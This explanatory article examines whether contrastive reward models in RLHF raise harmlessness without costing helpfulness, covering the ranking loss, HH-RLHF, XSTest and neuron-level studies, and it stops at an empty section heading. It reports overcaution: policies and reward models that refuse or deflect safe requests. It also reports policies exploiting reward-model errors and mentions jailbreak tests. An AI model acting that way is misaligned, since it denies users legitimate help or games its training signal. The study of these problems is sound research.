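# Contrastive reward models in RLHF: do they improve harmlessness without reducing helpfulness?

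## How a reward model learns from preferred and dispreferred responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give any response to a prompt a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. They use this method to make chat assistants more helpful (they do what the user asks, and do it well) and more harmless (they do not assist with dangerous requests or produce abusive text).

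The reward model is the weak point because the language model also learns the reward model's errors. Several research groups have tried to improve the reward by adding another contrast between good and bad responses, and they report gains in both harmlessness and helpfulness. To judge those reports, readers need some background on how the training works and how researchers score the result.

### The training pipeline

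*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline that most later work follows. It begins with a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text. Human labelers write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model.

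The next step is to collect preference pairs. About 40 contract labelers in that project ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, but its final layer outputs a numerical score instead of predicting the next word. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores.

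### The ranking loss

To train the reward model, developers need a formula that turns a human choice into a numerical error. The usual one rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which converts any gap d into a number between 0 and 1. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

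L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Some worked values:

| Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Difference | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |

When the preferred and dispreferred responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. Raising the preferred response's score by one point cuts the loss to 0.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2.0 and 1.0 produce the same loss as 7.0 and 6.0. The loss is highest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and those pairs also produce the strongest correction. This helps when the human label is right, but a wrong label produces the strongest correction when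 the model had ranked the pair correctly, which is one reason researchers worry about noisy preference data.

Only differences between scores count, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalised objective described below. This result is directly relevant to methods that subtract a baseline from the reward.

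The loss also creates a safety problem because it reflects only which response was better, not whether either was acceptable. In a public safety dataset of 297,000 comparisons, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, found pairs in which the preferred answer was labeled "unsafe". They kept only the pairs with a safe preferred answer, about 105,000. Without such a filter, a reward model learns to score the better of two harmful answers above the worse one. That ranking is correct, but it doesn't show the model that a refusal would have been better than both.

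The method works reasonably well within its limits. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether the gaps between scores matched how often people preferred one response to the other. The match was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

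### PPO and the KL penalty

With the reward model fixed, PPO looks for a policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

where y is a response that the policy generates for prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets how much that movement costs. For a single response the deduction is β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response under the policy, divided by its probability under the SFT model. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to produce it. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the reward drops from 2.0 to 1.77. PPO makes high-reward responses more likely in many small updates, and clips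 each update so that the policy cannot change much at once.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for constraining the policy. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and an unconstrained policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring kind of answer. An experiment by Bai and colleagues illustrates the first. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one of the two and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher average scores than the held-out one, so some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting that model's errors.

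The penalty's practical effect is less clear. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Chen, Zheng and colleagues cited that small value when they omitted the penalty from their runs with contrastive reward models in *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (2024). Shen and colleagues kept it. "PPO" therefore refers to somewhat different procedures in different papers, and comparisons across papers have to account for this.

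Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the score in the ranking loss with β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the SFT model's.

### The HH-RLHF dataset

Most experiments on contrastive methods use HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which Bai and colleagues collected in two parts. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for advice, information or help with a writing task, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming") and picked the *more harmful* reply, which becomes the rejected one in training.

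In a made-up example for the helpfulness part, someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One reply explains how to blot the stain and soak it in cold water, and the other suggests looking it up online. The worker picks the explanation, which becomes the chosen response. In a made-up example for the harmlessness part, someone asks for help planning a bank robbery. One reply suggests a time of day with few guards, and the other declines and says that people could get hurt. The worker picks the advice about guards as more harmful, so the refusal becomes the chosen response.

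Bai and colleagues list about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. They dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and they let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore fits one group's fairly noisy judgements. In the harmlessness comparisons, workers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, which contributes to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

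### What "contrastive" means

Contrastive learning trains a model by comparing examples that belong together (positives) with examples that do not (negatives). In a loose sense, every reward model trained on preference pairs does this. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection formal. It starts from a standard contrastive objective that estimates the mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) between the policy and an imagined model that writes only preferred responses. With exactly one positive and one negative per prompt, this estimate reduces to the ranking loss, and a particular choice of scoring function turns it into the DPO loss. The word "contrastive" therefore does not distinguish a new method from the standard one. Papers that advertise a contrastive method use the word more narrowly, and not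 all in the same way.

Chen and colleagues add a contrastive loss, with a chosen weight, to the ranking loss. The new loss applies to representations, the lists of numbers the reward model uses to encode a text before scoring it. They make two slightly perturbed representations of the same input and train the model to keep these similar to each other and different from the representations of other inputs.

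Other methods build the contrast into the data by choosing which texts to compare. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, increase the similarity between representations of successive stages of preferred responses and reduce it for randomly sampled ones. This method also works through representations, but here the preference data determine what counts as a positive. Another approach generates the pair from two opposed prompts, one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one.

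The contrastive reward of Shen and colleagues changes how PPO uses the reward model's score, without changing the reward model itself. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample several responses to each prompt from the SFT model and average their rewards. During training, they subtract this average from the reward of each new response. If a response scores 2.0 and the baseline responses average 1.5, the contrastive reward is 0.5 before they rescale it. The method is not strictly a contrastive reward *model*, but it also aims to limit the damage from reward errors.

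Evidence for one of these techniques does not apply to the others. Changing the representations can alter how the reward model ranks two responses to the same prompt, but subtracting a per-prompt average leaves that ranking unchanged.

### How researchers compare the trained models

The usual measure is the win rate. Two models answer the same test prompts, and for each prompt a judge (a person, a strong language model such as GPT-4, or an independent reward model) picks the better response or declares a tie. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new model's response. Net win rate is the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points. A model with 40% wins, 45% ties and 15% losses has a net win rate of 25 points, and so does one with 60% wins, 5% ties and 35% losses. The second wins more often but also loses more than twice as often, so it helps to see all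 three rates.

Tie rates depend partly on the procedure. GPT-4's verdict sometimes changes when the order of the two responses is swapped, and Shen and colleagues counted these reversals as ties. For their human-assisted results, three annotators then voted on the tied cases. Chen and colleagues instead put the responses in random order. They used 100 ordinary prompts to test helpfulness and 100 red-teaming prompts to test harmlessness, but for both sets they instructed GPT-4 to give a single verdict covering both qualities. A win on a red-teaming prompt can therefore reflect a more helpful answer as well as a safer one.

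The choice of opponent matters as much as the judge. Both groups compared their models with three:

- the SFT model, which has had no reinforcement learning;
- the standard PPO baseline, a policy trained with PPO on a reward model that used only the ranking loss, with no contrastive addition;
- a model trained with DPO.

Beating the SFT model mainly shows that preference training had an effect. Beating DPO shows that one whole training method did better than another, but not which part of it made the difference. Only the comparison with standard PPO comes close to isolating the effect of the added contrast, so it is the best one to look at first in a results table. These experiments date from 2024, and the main comparisons use Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Bai and colleagues had already warned against extrapolating from small models, after finding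 that RLHF lowered small models' scores on general language tasks but raised those of larger models.

Showing that contrastive methods improve harmlessness without reducing helpfulness takes two tests. The first is whether harmlessness rises compared with standard PPO. A clearly positive net win rate on harmful prompts is direct evidence of this if the judge is reliable. The second is whether the results rule out a meaningful fall in helpfulness. This is harder to establish because a small experiment can easily miss a real decline. Researchers have to decide how large a fall would matter, such as five points of net win rate, and the confidence interval has to exclude a fall of that size. The same trained model has to pass both tests, because an assistant that refused every request would do well on harmlessness but be useless.

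## Why one reward model struggles to serve both goals

Helpfulness and harmlessness already conflicted in the project that produced HH-RLHF, two years before the contrastive methods appeared. Early in that project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies answered anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated way. If a user expressed any displeasure, for example, the policies recommended therapy or other professional help. This made them much less useful.

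The researchers concluded that they had optimised harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, and the reward scores fit this conclusion. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's average score had risen to the top end of the scores in the comparison data, while on helpfulness prompts it was still within the ordinary range. Refusing is also easier to learn than helping. A policy can score very well on red-teaming prompts by recognising a harmful request and replying with something like "I can't answer that", whereas giving good advice takes knowledge and skill.

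The labeling procedure made the problem worse. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the data beyond the first turn gave the models no examples of a really good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues had in mind a reply that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They eased the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but described this as a partial solution. They recommended that workers choose the best reply in future, although in early trials some workers who had to provoke bad behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply got confused and recorded the wrong choice.

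Changing the mix of prompts did not change the reward model, which had the same conflict. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other kind, which means that the patterns it learned from one dataset were often reversed in the other.

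Mixed data worked much better, especially in large models. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Adding a third kind of data, comparisons of text summaries, didn't reduce large reward models' performance on either task. So the difficulty is specific to these two goals, or to the way people labeled the data for them, rather than simply a result of training one model on several tasks.

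### What the harmlessness labels reward

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen responses in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had presumably chosen them because the alternative was worse. A single annotator labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a modest error rate would not change the overall pattern.

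A reward model that fits these pairs learns to score "I don't understand the question" above a real answer on a sensitive subject. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that oversimplified goals and poor data cause much of the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which researchers have come to treat as unavoidable. Small policies that they trained on the full dataset refused more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones.

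Better examples would help, but they would not solve the problem of hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this term for anything that affected a human's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In HH-RLHF, workers received different instructions for the two parts of the dataset. The reward model receives only the conversation and the two replies, so the instruction is hidden context.

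When the labelers' instructions are hidden from the reward model, training it with the ranking loss and unlimited data provably makes it order responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another candidate, taken over all the candidates and the hidden instructions. In effect, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are pooled as votes that determine a single ranking.

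A two-response case shows the consequence. Suppose that a prompt has one answer that complies and one that refuses, that every helpfulness worker picks the compliant answer, and that every harmlessness worker picks the refusal. About 73% of HH-RLHF consists of helpfulness comparisons. If the labels for this prompt came in the same proportion, the score gap that minimises the average ranking loss would be

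ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

in favour of the compliant answer. The danger of the request does not enter the formula. With equal numbers of both labels the best gap would be zero, and the reward model would have no preference at all.

The problem is milder in practice because the two parts of the dataset contain different prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness part covers cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness part covers slurs, crime and piracy. The reward model can therefore often infer from the prompt which instruction the worker had. Bai and colleagues suggested that their models may do essentially this, first classifying the conversation and then scoring the response accordingly. The inference is least reliable for prompts with features of both parts, such as an innocent question phrased in violent language or a dangerous request presented as an ordinary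 task.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the second kind with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful response. They paired a safe response with a harmful one for each jailbreak and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did so for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, one trained only on harmlessness data for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the same models were right 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time. The combined model was therefore worse on each test than the model trained only for that goal. The harmlessness-only model scored about at chance on helpfulness, whereas the one in Bai and colleagues' experiments scored far below chance, so how strongly the goals conflict seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

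The researchers also trained a variant of the reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response instead of one score. This let them estimate how much of the variation in preferences the text explained. The estimate was 0.89 for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data when each was used alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. Some of the disagreement is therefore in the combined labels, and more training on the same labels would not remove it.

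### Testing reward models for over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing or evading a request that is safe to answer. A standard test for it is XSTest, a set of prompts by Paul Röttger and colleagues. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes XSTest as having 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, in ten categories, and 200 matched prompts that a model should refuse. A question like "How do I kill a process on my computer?" would belong in the first group.

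Researchers score refusals of safe and unsafe prompts separately. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), for example, reports the first as over-refusal and the second as the desired behaviour. The two rates often rise and fall together. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compared four models on a similar benchmark and found that those that refused the fewest safe prompts also tended to refuse fewer unsafe ones.

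XSTest was made for language models that write responses, but it can also test reward models if each prompt is paired with two responses, one that complies and one that refuses. The reward model is correct if it scores the helpful answer higher on "should respond" prompts and the refusal higher on "should refuse" prompts. Under the rubrics in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), AI judges penalise unnecessary refusal or deflection on the first kind of prompt and any compliance on the second.

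Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used these pairs in the most detailed study of the conflict so far. They took six small language models, three from the SmolLM2 family and three from the GPT-2 family. From each they trained a reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, another on the harmlessness part and a third on both, and they repeated everything with three random seeds. That makes 54 reward models, all trained with the ordinary ranking loss. Their average accuracy on the XSTest pairs was:

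| Training data | Should respond | Should refuse | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% | 51.4% |
| Mixed | 63.9% | 86.1% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher on about 94% of the safe prompts. The helpfulness-only models made the opposite mistake, scoring compliance higher on nearly 89% of the unsafe prompts. Neither group had learned much about which requests are dangerous. A reward model that always favoured refusal would be right on 0% of the safe prompts and 100% of the unsafe ones, a mean of 50%, and the single-goal models averaged barely more than that.

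Tanwar and Atanasova stress that the mixed models score below the specialists, by 27 points on safe prompts and 13 on unsafe ones, although they were trained on every comparison used for either specialist. But the specialists' high scores come from a nearly uniform preference for one type of response, so they overstate how well the specialists distinguish safe from unsafe requests. Judged by the mean of the two scores, only the mixed models make this distinction to any real degree. They still make it poorly, scoring the refusal higher on more than a third of safe prompts.

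On this evidence, a larger reward model would fix only part of the problem. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the smallest SmolLM2 model (135 million parameters) reached 64.4% with mixed data, against 70.3% and 70.6% for the two specialists on their own data. At the largest size (1.7 billion), the gap nearly closed, with 73.2% for the mixed model against 74.5% and 73.8%. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that large reward models cope better with mixtures. On XSTest, however, the larger size helped mainly with refusals. The mixed model's accuracy on "should refuse" pairs rose from 69.7% at the smallest size to 98.1% at the largest, close to the harmlessness-only model. Its accuracy on "should respond" pairs rose only from 66.1% to 68.1%, while the largest helpfulness-only model reached 95.6%. A reward model can therefore show almost no trade-off on its own test data and still over-reward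 refusals of safe prompts that sound unsafe.

On a separate set of 100 dangerous requests, the mixed models scored the refusal higher only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmlessness-only models. Policies trained against such a reward could be both over-cautious about alarming words and too compliant with some dangerous requests.

### How much the mixed models keep

To summarise what mixed training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. They take all the test cases that at least one of the two specialists gets right, and ask what share of them the mixed model also gets right:

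retention = |mixed correct ∩ (helpful correct ∪ harmless correct)| / |helpful correct ∪ harmless correct|

Retention is the share of cases the mixed model gets right out of those that at least one specialist gets right. The reported average is 0.62 for harmlessness tasks and 0.57 for helpfulness tasks. Retention was highest for simple behaviour, at 0.96 on one set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons and 0.87 on refusals of offensive requests. It was about 0.24 on a set in which the worse response looks more helpful.

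These averages need careful interpretation. Where the specialists tend to make opposite choices, one of them is right on almost every pair, so retention is close to plain accuracy. On XSTest's "should refuse" pairs, retention is 0.86 and the mixed model's accuracy is 86%. The low figures on deceptive comparisons are also ambiguous. On that set, the harmlessness-only models were right 74% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers. But the harmlessness-only models may instead score helpful-looking responses lower in general, which is correct whenever such a response is the wrong one. If so, mixed training has not destroyed a valuable skill.

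The clearer loss is in signal strength. Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists'. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves as the reward, so a correct ranking with a small margin gives the policy a weaker training signal.

### Shared neurons inside the reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the conflict inside the models. They selected the 10% of each specialist's neurons with the highest average activation on that specialist's data. The selections for the two goals shared about half their neurons, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer, so chance alone doesn't explain the overlap.

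Ablating neurons, which here means setting their activations to zero, shows how much a model's accuracy depends on them. In the mixed models, ablating the neurons shared by both goals lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating neurons specific to one goal never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. The mixed models evidently depend on the shared neurons for both kinds of judgement.

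Ablation in the specialists does not clearly show that the goals suppress each other, because damage to the reward signal as a whole would produce much the same pattern, with high accuracies falling and very low ones rising. Removing the harmlessness neurons from a harmlessness-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and raised its accuracy on XSTest's "should respond" pairs from 6% to 33%. Most of the other large changes also moved accuracy toward the 50% expected from guessing, and reward scores shrank toward zero.

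Activation patching is a better test because it replaces activations instead of deleting them. The researchers ran a specialist on an input, copied the activations of chosen neurons into the mixed model as it processed the same input, and recorded whether the mixed model's accuracy rose or fell. They did this once with the helpfulness specialist and once with the harmlessness specialist. A task scored +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

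If the shared neurons carried information that both goals use, such as what the request is about, the score should be positive. On harmlessness tasks, patching the shared neurons gave −0.50, while patching either randomly chosen neurons or neurons specific to one goal gave +0.375. So on these tasks the shared neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which specialist supplied the activations. On helpfulness tasks the score for shared neurons was −0.04, too close to zero to support the same claim. The evidence that the two goals conflict inside the model is therefore fairly good for judgements about safety but weak elsewhere.

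The study has other limits. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, less than a quarter of the size used in the main contrastive experiments, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, so any link between these scores and an assistant's actual refusals is inferred. They also did not test a contrastive loss, so their results describe the baseline that contrastive methods have to improve on.

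### Correlations across responses and reward models

The conflict also shows up when each goal has its own reward model. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, generated responses with Phi-2, a small language model, and scored each one with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The Spearman rank correlation between the two scores was −0.51 for prompts from HH-RLHF and −0.61 for prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. This correlation runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

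More helpful responses tended to score as less harmless. But a correlation of −0.51 means one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so many responses still do well on both. The scores also come from reward models, not people. If a harmlessness reward model scores refusals too highly, as the ones in Tanwar and Atanasova's study did, some of the negative correlation comes from that error.

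A second correlation, from a comparison of reward models, is weaker evidence than it first appears. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 18,000 preference pairs, with prompts mainly from real users, covering 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Zhou and colleagues tested both dedicated reward models and general language models acting as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first at picking the most helpful of several responses (70.5%) but scored only 51.8% on harmlessness. Among the top ten models, the rankings on the two goals had a correlation of −0.57, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that a reward model can hardly be competitive at both.

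Across the whole leaderboard, however, helpfulness and harmlessness scores have a correlation of about +0.8 on the task of picking the best of several responses, because stronger models tend to be better at both. The negative correlation appears only among the top ten models, which are ranked by their average over the two goals. A model that is mediocre at one goal must be very good at the other to reach the top ten, and this alone can create a negative correlation. With ten models, −0.57 is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. RMB's figures are compatible with a trade-off among the top models but don't establish one, and they show that a better reward model can improve on both goals at once.

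### A prediction for contrastive methods

Contrastive additions to the reward model are meant to separate chosen and rejected responses more clearly. This should help with some of the problems above, since the mixed models had narrow margins and confused alarming words with dangerous requests. If a contrastive loss produces representations that distinguish such words from such requests, the reward model could become both safer and more helpful. The improvement in the larger SmolLM2 models shows that some of the conflict depends on how well the model can tell prompts apart.

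Contradictory labels limit how well any reward model that sees only the text can fit the data, however it arranges its internal representations. In the two-response example, where 73% of labels favour the compliant answer and 27% the refusal, no scoring function can bring the average ranking loss below 0.58. With an even split the minimum is 0.69, the same as for a model that gives every response an equal score. A wider gap between the scores would fit one group of labels better and the other worse. To get below the minimum, the model needs different labels or further information, such as which goal a comparison was about. Methods that train separate models for the two goals supply that information. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) supplies it in another way. On harmless prompts, its approach averages a general reward with the verdict of a judge that looks only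 for refusals.

A method that pushes chosen and rejected responses further apart could even do harm when the chosen response is bad, because it would reward that response more strongly. In nearly half of the harmlessness comparisons that Chehbouni and colleagues read, the worker had chosen a response in which the model had simply failed. Contrastive methods would therefore probably raise harmlessness scores on HH-RLHF fairly easily. Whether they also increase over-refusal depends on how they treat safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, which are rare among ordinary helpfulness prompts.

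## Adding a contrastive loss to the reward model

Chen and colleagues at Fudan University ran the most direct test of whether adding a contrastive loss makes an assistant safer without making it less useful. They kept the preference pairs and the ranking loss, and added a second loss that acts on the reward model's internal representations. The policy trained with the best of their four variants beat the standard PPO baseline on 66 of 100 harmful prompts and lost on 7. It also did somewhat better on ordinary prompts. But the other three variants gained far less on harmful prompts, and the contrastive reward models differed from the baseline in more than the added loss.

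### Overlapping representations

In the usual reward-model design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, a small linear layer reads the final representation of the prompt and response, often the one at the last token, and outputs the score:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the representation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Two responses with nearly the same h therefore get nearly the same score, even if people preferred one to the other.

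Chen and colleagues argue that this is a common problem. They took a reward model trained only with the ranking loss and plotted its representations of held-out HH-RLHF responses using t-SNE, which compresses the representations into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. The overlap was smaller in a reward model trained with one of their contrastive losses.

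This plot is weak evidence of a problem, because the ranking loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 5 and 4 on one prompt, and 2 and 1 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the two groups overlap in the plot because the rejected response to the first prompt scores higher than the chosen response to the second. The difference between the two scores in each pair would be more informative.

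Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured that distance and showed why it matters. When a reward model learns from one pair, the size of the update to its score layer is

|σ(d) − 1| · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

where d is the gap between the two scores. The first factor is the model's error on the pair, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and close to 0 when the chosen response is far ahead. The second is the distance between the representations. Suppose a model gives equal scores to both responses in two different pairs. If the responses are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second, the updates have sizes 5 and 0.5, although the model is equally wrong about both. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in updates to the whole network: among pairs with almost the same error, the updates grew with distance.

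This suggests that a contrastive loss could help by pushing similar responses apart, so that the ranking loss corrects the model more strongly when it confuses them. But Xie and colleagues found that safety pairs, in which one response typically refuses and the other complies, are already far apart. The closest pairs were in reasoning, where a right answer and a wrong one may differ by a single step. If this explanation is right, extra separation should help with reasoning more than with harmlessness.

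### Noise in the labels

Chen and colleagues also wanted to make the reward model less dependent on noisy labels. The low agreement between the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers does not show which labels in HH-RLHF are doubtful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a January 2024 technical report by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, tried to identify them. Several people, including Chen, worked on both the report and the later paper.

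Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models and used them to score both responses in each comparison. A preference is strong if the models consistently score the chosen response well above the rejected one. A gap near zero suggests an ambiguous pair, and a clearly negative gap suggests a wrong label. They found that weak and strong preferences affected reward-model training differently, and they proposed ways to limit the influence of incorrect and ambiguous labels. Their group's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), includes a copy of HH-RLHF with a preference strength for every comparison.

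Voting can find labels that conflict with the general pattern in a dataset, but it cannot easily find errors repeated throughout. Chehbouni and colleagues often found nonsense among the chosen replies in the harmlessness data. Ten reward models trained on that data could all learn to score nonsense above better replies, and their votes would then match the faulty labels.

A contrastive loss that uses no preference labels is unaffected by wrong ones, but it can't correct them either. When a label is wrong, the ranking loss still raises the score of the worse response, and representations that separate the two responses more clearly make the wrong label easier to fit. It is therefore unclear whether adding the contrastive loss reduces or increases the harm from label noise.

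### Two copies of each response

The method starts by making two slightly different representations of the same text. Chen and colleagues do this with dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero. They run each prompt and response through the reward model twice, with 5% dropout after the attention layers and in the feed-forward layers. The two representations differ because each pass zeroes a different random selection of activations.

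They tried two versions of what to compare:

- In the single-response version, each chosen or rejected response has its own representation. A batch of 16 preference pairs gives 32 of them, with two copies of each.
- In the difference version, they subtract the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's. The same batch gives 16 differences, with two copies of each. The names of these variants end in "-diff".

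The difference version is closer to what the reward model has to learn. If two responses to a bank-robbery request share a topic and much of their wording, subtraction should cancel some of what they have in common and leave more of what distinguishes the refusal from the advice.

Chen and colleagues combined each version with two contrastive losses, SimCSE and SwAV, which makes four variants.

### The SimCSE loss

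Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, developed this loss to represent sentences so that similar meanings lie close together. It treats the two copies of an input as a positive pair and every other input in the batch as a negative. For input i, with copies s and t, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢˢ, hᵢᵗ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢˢ, hⱼᵗ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all inputs j in the batch, including i. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. In effect, the loss trains the model to pick out an input's second copy from all the second copies in the batch.

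Take a made-up batch of three responses: a refusal to help with a bank robbery, a reply that gives advice about the guards, and an explanation of how to remove a wine stain. Suppose the first copy of the refusal has a similarity of 0.90 to its own second copy, 0.85 to the advice about guards and 0.30 to the stain explanation. With τ = 0.1, the refusal's own copy gets a probability of

e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁸·⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.62

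and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.48. If training lowers the similarity between the refusal and the advice from 0.85 to 0.60, the probability rises to about 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Most of the pressure falls on the closest negative, which here happens to be the harmful reply.

The random differences between the copies are essential. On a benchmark that compares a model's similarity scores with people's ratings, Gao and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.825 with 10% dropout, the best of the rates they tried. The correlation fell to 0.711 with no dropout, and to 0.436 when dropout used the same random selection for both copies. In both of these cases the copies are identical, so the model isn't trained to keep slightly different versions of a text together.

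Gao and colleagues explain the benefit with two measurements, alignment and uniformity. Alignment is the average squared distance between representations that should match. Uniformity measures how evenly all representations spread over the space. Pretrained language models do poorly on uniformity because their representations tend to occupy a narrow cone, where even unrelated sentences look similar. The SimCSE loss spreads the representations out, while the dropout copies keep alignment from getting much worse.

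It's less clear that dropout is the best way to make the copies. Gao and colleagues found that dropout worked better than cropping the sentence, deleting words or replacing words with synonyms. The later *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) reports that cropping works better for text embeddings. Cropping would be risky in a reward model, though, because it could remove the one dangerous sentence from a harmful response. The contrastive loss would then train the model to treat the harmful response and its harmless copy as the same.

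### The SwAV loss

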